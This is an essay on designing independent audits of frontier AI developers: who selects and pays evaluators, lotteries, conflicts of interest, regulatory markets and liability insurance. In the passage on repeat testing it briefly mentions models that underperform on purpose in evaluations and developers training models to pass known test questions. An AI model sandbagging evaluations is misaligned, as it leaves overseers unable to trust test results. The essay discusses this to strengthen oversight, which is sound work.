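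Under the second route, the European Commission makes the choice rather than the developer. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This power is for specific investigations rather than routine yearly audits. The Commission can use it if the information a developer has supplied is insufficient, or to investigate large-scale risks.

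The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. It also can't have audited the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

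| Measure | Legal force | Who picks the auditor | Who pays, and rules on the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, as the Institute for Law & AI described it | Later report of a signed IVO law | Developer | Developer |
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted | Developer, from up to five approved bodies | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | OpenAI picked its own | Transluce takes no fee for its pilot |
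| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developer | No fixed fee |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | European Commission | European Commission |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force | Platform | Platform, and the fee can't depend on the result |

Only Article 92 lets someone other than the audited company choose the auditor, and none of these measures sets the auditor's fee. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can still pay its auditor a generous flat fee or hire a different one the next year. The ten-year limit is also long compared with the six years for which South Korean companies can freely choose their auditor.

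The Digital Services Act is stronger on access and publication. A platform must give its auditor the relevant data, let the auditor into its premises and answer the auditor's questions, and must not interfere with the audit. It must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential or dangerous material from the public version, but it must send the full report to the regulators and explain what it removed. By contrast, Transluce's unredacted report on OpenAI will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

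These rules now apply to OpenAI because ChatGPT is on the Commission's list of very large search engines. The yearly audit will cover how OpenAI meets its duties under the Act for ChatGPT, including how it deals with risks the service poses to the public. The audit may not cover models that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce can examine such models but not write about them.

Supporters and critics of compulsory audits disagree about how companies would respond. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent developers from staging tests for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations that commission an assessment only to comply with a law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Gujarat's experience suggests that a legal duty can produce either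 result. Plants there had to get audits under both the old and new schemes, but the new scheme changed how auditors got their work and pay and whether anyone checked them.

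## Which of these designs would work for AI developers

Italy's lottery drew from thousands of accountants, and Gujarat's engineers could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee only a handful of developers and have few evaluators to choose from, who mostly know one another. The questions those evaluators had to answer would often have no agreed answer. Some designs work much better than others under these conditions.

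### Few developers and few evaluators

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had over 100 technical staff. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people, so engagements of that size at six developers would take 36 people, about twice Apollo's staff at the start of the year.

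Evaluators also specialise. Apollo works mainly on deception, Transluce on what happens inside models, and SecureBio, another non-profit, on biological risks. A regulator that needs a biological evaluation can't use most of the evaluators on a general register, so it has to count K separately for each subject.

More firms could audit a developer's security than could study the inside of a model. Many companies already hire penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, and auditors who certify security controls. Few of these testers and auditors know how to protect a model's weights, but they could learn. Law and accounting firms could examine how a developer makes decisions. Choosing the auditor by lottery is therefore more practical for audits of security and governance than for audits of a model's internals.

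Income caps are hard to apply because there are few AI developers. Accountants often treat 10% or 15% of yearly fees as the most that one client can safely provide. An evaluator that earned equal fees from six developers and had no other clients would get 16.7% of its income from each, which is above both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. A central fee pool avoids the problem because no single developer pays the evaluator.

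Appointing auditors is easier when there are few clients, because an official can consider six developers individually but not thousands of towns. Stein and colleagues point out that because the market is concentrated, there may be few enough audits for public bodies to do many of them directly.

### Standards and repeat measurements

Brundage and colleagues found no widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that were detailed enough. This affects a lottery least, because a regulator can pick an auditor at random without knowing what the audit should conclude. It is a bigger obstacle to paying auditors for accuracy, which requires a correct answer to compare their findings against.

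It also makes a fixed fee risky. A regulator that doesn't know what an audit will involve can't estimate the hours, and England's fee scale went wrong even with well-established accounting rules. A fixed hourly rate would suit AI audits better, with an outside body approving extra hours and computing. This rewards slow work to some extent, so the approving body needs staff who can tell whether a test is difficult or the auditor is padding the bill.

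Narrow questions are easier to audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommends asking whether an advertising system breaks a particular provision of American housing law, for example, rather than whether it is biased. An AI regulator could ask whether a filter blocks a fixed set of dangerous requests, rather than whether the model is safe. The answer would be clearer, but the audit may miss an important danger that the question doesn't cover.

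An AI model is easier to retest than a chimney's emissions because a saved copy of the model doesn't change. A plant's boiler may burn different fuel a week later, so the plant can blame changed conditions when two readings differ. Two evaluators can run the same test on the same checkpoint, so a developer can't use that excuse if their results differ by more than chance would explain. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with equal access, and measuring how often auditors agree when they see the same evidence.

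Gujarat's sealed water samples also have an equivalent for AI models. The developer could keep the checkpoint on its own secure machines while the regulator holds the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A second evaluator could then confirm months later that it was testing the same model. The evaluator would also need the same filters and connected software.

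Repeat tests can still give misleading results. If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the second team may be more skilled, so the finding doesn't prove that the first was lenient. A developer that keeps the first team's questions could train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to do this, and suggest planting marker data in the test that would later show whether they had. Some models may underperform on purpose, which could give both teams the same wrong result.

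Backchecks therefore work well for tests with a fixed model and a fixed question, but poorly for interviews and judgements about whether a company takes safety seriously. To assess skills that are hard to score in ordinary audits, a regulator could give evaluators a model deliberately trained to have a known fault and see who finds it.

### Long engagements and secrets

Brundage and colleagues recommend checking a developer's governance once or twice a year, each training run or release when it happens, and fast-changing software continuously. A developer won't want to delay a release while the regulator draws an evaluator at random, so the regulator would have to draw one for a fixed term and have it handle every release during that term.

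The term should be long enough that an evaluator doesn't spend much of it learning the developer's systems. If that takes four months, it uses up 33% of a one-year term but only 11% of a three-year term. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on compulsory rotation as mixed. In one study they cite, companies corrected more past accounts in the two years after a change of audit partner, perhaps because the new partner looked at them afresh. A three-year term with no early exit seems a reasonable starting point for AI, although nobody has tested it.

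Changing evaluators often would put AI developers' secrets at risk. An auditor who measures dust at a dye factory learns little about how the dyes are made, but an evaluator with access to training methods could learn a developer's most valuable secrets and then move to its closest rival. Stein and colleagues also warn that some test results could show how to misuse a model, and they want security clearances for people who examine highly capable models from the inside.

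Evaluators need security clearances before the draw, or the one selected may wait months to start. If the developer grants the clearances, it can reject a strict evaluator on security grounds, so a public body should do the vetting. The developer could still present evidence that a particular person is a risk. The need for clearances favours appointment and long terms, and it limits how many second evaluators a regulator can send in.

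### A regulator that acts on reports

In Gujarat, honest reports did little to clean up plants that were not at risk of penalties from the board. An honest report on a frontier developer may also change little if no official can delay a release, order a fix or impose a fine.

Raji and colleagues think an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal audit if the audited company selects and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

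Designs that take the choice of evaluator away from the developer most need legal powers. In a voluntary lottery, a developer that draws a strict evaluator can pull out. To prevent this, the developer would have to agree before the draw to accept the result, with a penalty large enough to deter it from withdrawing. Developers could leave a voluntary fee pool in the same way. An evaluator chosen by the developer can begin work without legal powers, which is a large part of why this arrangement came first.

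### Six developers and eight evaluators

Suppose a law requires six frontier developers to undergo an audit that lasts three years, and that a public body has accredited eight evaluators. Equity, past employment or contracts disqualify three of the eight from auditing each developer, though not the same three every time. Each developer therefore has five eligible evaluators. If the public body makes a fresh draw after every term, the chance that an evaluator returns to the same developer is

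1/K = 1/5 = 20%

whether its last report was honest or false. It would come back about once every 15 years on average.

This assumes that every evaluator is available for every draw. Now suppose that each has enough staff for only one developer at a time and that the public body draws for the six developers in turn. By the last draw, five evaluators are busy and three remain. If the conflicts of interest fall at random, the expected number still eligible is

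3 × 5/8 = 1.875

so K has fallen to about two without anybody cheating. There is also a chance of 1 in 56, or about 2%, that all three have a conflict.

The public body can do better by listing every complete set of six pairings that avoids conflicts and drawing one at random. At least one such set exists unless the same three evaluators have ties to all six developers. This prevents the order of the draws from leaving a developer without an evaluator, but it doesn't increase the number of evaluators.

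With K = 2, the chance of return is 50% and the average gap is only six years. As with the dye works, a little influence over the draw has more effect when the pool is small. The developer could offer a strict evaluator a research contract, which would create a conflict and keep the evaluator out of the next draw. With five eligible evaluators, this would raise each of the others' chances from 20% to 25%, but with two it would leave only one, so the developer would know who comes next.

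A rule against conflicts of interest can thus let a developer veto an evaluator by giving it a contract. To prevent this, the public body could ban accredited evaluators from taking contracts or investment from any frontier developer. Where possible, it could also exclude individuals instead of whole organisations. If one of the three disqualified evaluators had a conflict only because two of its staff used to work for the developer, keeping those two off the audit would raise K from five to six.

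Brundage and colleagues accept a similar compromise. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the developer, but let the developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Many specialists hold shares in AI companies, and shares in private companies can be hard to sell quickly. Excluding everyone who holds such shares could leave too few people to do the work.

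### Four ways to fill the same job

Suppose a developer's audit concerns biological weapons, and two of the five eligible evaluators specialise in the subject. In this invented example, a specialist notices 80% of serious problems and a generalist 40%. An evaluator reports 90% of what it notices if the developer didn't choose it, but only half if the developer did.

| Design | Chance that the evaluator notices a problem | Chance that the public learns of it |
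|---|---|---|
| Pure lottery among all five | 56% | 50% |
| Lottery between the two specialists | 80% | 72% |
| Public body appoints a specialist | 80% | 72% |
| Developer picks a specialist, and a lottery picks a second reviewer for a quarter of the work | 80% for the first evaluator | 47% |

In the last row, the first evaluator reports 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of problems. The second reviewer comes from the remaining four, of whom only one is a specialist. It notices 50% of the problems in its quarter of the work and reports 90% of those, or 11.25% of all problems. If the two evaluators miss or hide problems independently, the public learns of

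1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.1125) = 47%

The second reviewer helps mainly because the first evaluator knows somebody may check its work, and only a little by finding problems itself. If this made the first evaluator report 80% of what it noticed, instead of 50%, the last figure would rise to 68%. Whether the first evaluator would report more depends on the penalty for a bad report, so a second reviewer without a penalty mostly adds cost.

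A pure lottery would work poorly for AI developers because it ignores auditors' skill. Drawing from a skill band fixes that but leaves two auditors, and the developer can build relationships with both. In theory, appointment by an official achieves the same result if the official is neutral and chooses well. The official can also consider which auditors have spare staff and which one last audited the developer. But companies with a lot at stake would have one person to lobby.

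A public body could limit this power by publishing its scoring rule and drawing lots between evaluators with similar scores. A lottery within skill bands looks workable for security and governance audits, where outside firms could enlarge the pool. There may be too few evaluators qualified to examine models' internals for a lottery to add much to appointment there. Letting the developer choose the evaluator and assigning a second reviewer at random is the easiest design to introduce, because it leaves existing contracts unchanged. It would also start to produce evidence on how often evaluators disagree.

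### Appointment by expertise

Stein and colleagues came to favor appointment by comparing who does the auditing in nine industries. In their method, a government first assesses how critical an audit is, which depends on the possible harm, how well anyone understands the risk, how hard the company's claims are to verify and how sensitive the information is. It then asks who has the necessary staff and access, or could get them. Finally, it chooses a suitable type of auditor.

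Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation safety scored high on the first step, and public bodies were heavily involved in both. Private auditors did most of the work on radio devices, which were numerous and could do less harm. By this reasoning, public bodies or auditors they appoint should run the tests that need access to a model's internals or involve dangerous information. A private market under public supervision could handle governance, most security work and standard tests that use a model from the outside. Stein and colleagues also suggest assigning each audit to a firm with the right expertise from a pool, and paying for audits with a mix of public money and industry fees.

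They roughly estimate that a jurisdiction like the United States may need hundreds of public staff for this. They scaled the estimate to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so it is probably too low now. Most of the staff would need technical skills. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices directly, technical specialists make up more than 70% of the audit teams.

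Public bodies could hand the sensitive work over to private auditors once AI tests become more standard. In several of the nine industries, officials first learned from direct access to companies and then wrote clearer guidelines that private auditors could follow.

The comparison shows how governments have divided the work, but Stein and colleagues say they didn't measure how effective the audits were, so it doesn't show whether the governments chose well. The division that Stein and colleagues propose also has a weakness, because governance audits depend heavily on judgement, and the accounting experiments found that auditors' judgements leaned towards the client. A private firm could do these audits, but the developer shouldn't choose the firm.

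Raji and colleagues make that argument for AI audits in general. They describe two companies that sold AI hiring tools and arranged their own audits. Pymetrics helped frame the questions in its "cooperative audit". HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and made people sign a confidentiality agreement to read the report. Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that auditors be paid from a central fund.

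They also surveyed ten American third-party audit schemes. In six, the audited firm selects and pays a private auditor. In the other four, the regulator is in charge and the auditor is a public body. None has a private auditor appointed by a regulator, which is the design they recommend. They draw partly on the Gujarat trial for support. That trial is good evidence about auditing measurable pollution, but judging an AI developer's safeguards is a very different task.

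An authority that neither developers nor evaluators control would need to appoint the auditors. Raji and colleagues favour an oversight board, modelled on the PCAOB, that could require rotation, discipline auditors and ban consulting. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body, with many board members from outside both the AI and audit industries and several governments able to appoint and remove members. The PCAOB's recent budget cuts show why secure funding matters as much as who sits on the board.

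### Competing verifiers and Scholl's objection

The best-known alternative relies on competition. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one, but could choose which and switch later. Private regulators would compete on price and convenience but, in theory, not on safety, because each would have to meet the government's standard to keep its licence. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would cover.

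For example, to reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the government would appoint experts to license testing companies. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its tests justified high confidence that a model wouldn't give much help to non-state attackers. The experts would keep reassessing the companies as methods improved. Hadfield and Clark expect the chance to profit from better methods to attract investors and draw engineers away from AI companies. They doubt that a government could attract the same talent or take the same technical risks.

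A licensed private regulator could also operate in several countries. A developer might then satisfy both the US and Japanese governments through one testing company, even if they never agreed on common rules.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers certified by an authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, turned his approach into model legislation. The IVO bills originated from this work.

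Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that verifiers in such a market would do the minimum that the government required and compete on speed and cost, because a verifier that did more would lose clients. He compares them to rating agencies before 2008, which the government had also certified and which weren't penalized until about a decade later. He adds that fines for poor audits can be small, citing the $745,000 fine for the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange.

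The small number of developers makes his objection stronger. If five verifiers shared six developers, they would average 1.2 clients each, so losing one client could mean losing nearly all of a verifier's income. DeAngelo's reason for trusting large auditors, that they have many other clients to lose, would hardly apply. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, assumes that there may be far fewer regulators than AI companies, but notes that this depends on whether the market covers AI companies in general or only a few leading developers. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI.

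Hadfield and Clark argue that the rating agencies show what happens when a government fails to supervise, because the agencies were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. They draw the same lesson from Boeing's 737 MAX. The American aviation authority's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly said before the crashes. Hadfield and Clark would have governments measure results and revoke licences, and they expect verifiers to report rivals who cheat.

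This is a better answer for self-driving cars than for frontier AI. Cars have enough accidents for a government to compare verifiers by accident rate. Suppose instead that a careless verifier leaves a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, ten times the chance under a careful one. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is

0.99¹⁰ = 90% for the careless verifier

0.999¹⁰ = 99% for the careful one

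A government that judged verifiers by disasters alone would usually find no difference between them after a decade. It would have to inspect their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to provide. Hadfield and Clark also argue that supervising five or ten regulators is easier than supervising 1,000 companies, but with only six frontier developers, this would save the government almost no work.

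Fathom defends IVOs in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* on the ground that one body builds the system, another tests it and a third sets the standard. That is better than a developer judging itself, but it doesn't help with Scholl's problem, because the developer still chooses which tester to pay. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports independent checks by noting that drug companies don't get the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. But a public authority makes that decision, and the company can't pick a different one.

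Fathom concedes in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that only governments can set basic requirements for everyone. This is hard to reconcile with a scheme that developers can decline to join.

Scholl sees a trade-off in random assignment, which would end shopping for lenient verifiers but also end the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. The trade-off is less strict than he suggests, because verifiers could compete for assignments instead of clients. A regulator could give verifiers a better chance of being drawn if their earlier work held up under a second review. Verifiers would then gain from better methods, and no developer could reward them for leniency. A weighted draw like this requires work that can be scored and more than two or three verifiers, so it would probably have to start with standard tests and security audits.

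### Insurers as the client

The Institute for Law & AI would replace IVOs with compulsory liability insurance. The developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that misjudged the risk would have to pay claims out of its own money, so insurers would have a reason to send in evaluators that looked hard for problems.

In 2002, after Enron, the accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed a similar scheme for company accounts, called financial statement insurance. A company would buy cover for investors' losses from errors in its accounts, and the insurer would appoint and pay the auditor. The company would publish the premium and the amount of cover, so investors could see how risky the insurer thought its accounts were. A company with poor accounts could still shop around for an insurer, but a lenient insurer would lose money on it. The scheme didn't replace company-hired auditing,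 so we can't judge from it how well the AI version would work.

Insurers sometimes act like private regulators. An essay from the Institute for Law and AI explains that they profit from reducing risk, because lower premiums attract customers and fewer accidents mean fewer claims. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive. Insurers have begun to play a similar role with smaller AI companies. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, some of these companies buy insurance to win business customers, and have to adopt the safeguards the insurer requires.

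Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Car insurers have millions of accidents to learn from, while nobody has comparable data on a frontier model causing a disaster. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 billion, and estimates of the yearly chance of a full claim range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The expected claim is then anywhere from

0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million to 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

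An insurer that believes the lowest estimate of the risk can offer the cheapest policy and win the business. It may collect premiums for decades before anyone learns that the estimate was wrong. Rating agencies have the same problem, but an insurer at least has some capital to lose.

The limit on the policy also weakens the insurer's interest in safety. Suppose a catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion and an evaluation would reduce its yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1 billion a year to society but only $10 million to the insurer, whose payout is capped at $10 billion. If the evaluation cost $20 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to buy it.

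Some insurers are trying to limit their exposure even to much smaller losses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box".

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* traces the difficulty to missing information. Insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist, so they can't tell good risks from bad. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a proper way to verify customers' controls. If AI insurance follows the same path, insurers will need credible audits before they can price the risk, so they are unlikely to create the audit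 system themselves.

Two proposals aim to raise more money to cover losses from AI disasters. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, like insurance premiums. If a defined disaster happened, they would lose some or all of the money they put in. Regulators could make a minimum amount of cover a condition of a developer's licence. The payments investors demanded would give the public a rough price for the risk, but investors, like insurers, would have to estimate the unknown probability of a disaster.

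Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge them according to risk. Participation would be compulsory for developers of models above a certain size. The government could then reward safer behaviour without going through an insurance company. Trout acknowledges that the financial case for government insurance fails for a disaster that threatens human existence, because no government could pay for one either.

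Insurance looks more useful for frequent, moderate losses, such as data leaks, faulty software and fraud, where insurers can learn from claims. Even there, a regulator would have to require publication of the audit reports, because an insurer wants an accurate report for itself but has little reason to share it with the public and may prefer to keep it from competitors.

### Access, editing and social ties

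A developer that can't choose its evaluator can still decide how much to help it. It might answer a lenient evaluator the same day and make a strict one wait three weeks for the same records. A lottery doesn't prevent this, but the regulator could reduce it by fixing the access terms before the draw, so that whichever evaluator is drawn would get the same models, records, interviews and computing power.

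Even a well-staffed audit can miss problems if the company selects what the auditor sees. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of PwC's factory inspections, in which the accounting firm missed several major violations partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Advance notice can also distort what an auditor sees. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients rated wards as cleaner during inspection periods. An AI developer could similarly tighten its monitoring while evaluators were on site, so evaluators need to see past records as well as current practice.

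When a client withholds evidence, financial auditors can qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions if a developer refuses access without a good reason, and they want a fair way to settle disputes. Refusing would then harm the developer, but only if customers, investors or a regulator treated a missing opinion as bad news.

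Changing who pays the evaluator also doesn't change who edits the report. A fund could pay for an excellent investigation, and the developer could still redact the report so heavily that readers can't judge it. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, sending the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and using arbitration for disputes over redactions. METR has already done part of this by reading the unredacted version of a developer's safety document, which let it tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

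Shared staff are harder to deal with because the best evaluators often gained their skills at a developer. Hadfield and Clark note that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre that METR grew out of and later joined the US government's AI safety institute. Such careers provide expertise, but they also mean that a public body that appoints auditors may have personal ties to both developers and evaluators.

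Distance helped to weaken personal ties between auditors and the people they audited in Italy, but AI evaluators and developers are less spread out. The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are all in the United States or Britain, and evaluators may have friends and former colleagues in common with the people they examine and attend the same professional meetings. A regulator could bring in evaluators from other countries, but they would find it harder to get security clearance.

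An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day also has a reason to avoid a harsh report, even if a lottery picked the evaluator and a public fund paid for the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between evaluators and developers. A long period would protect audits from this pressure, but it would also close off the most obvious next job for many of the few hundred specialists, and some might decide not to become evaluators.
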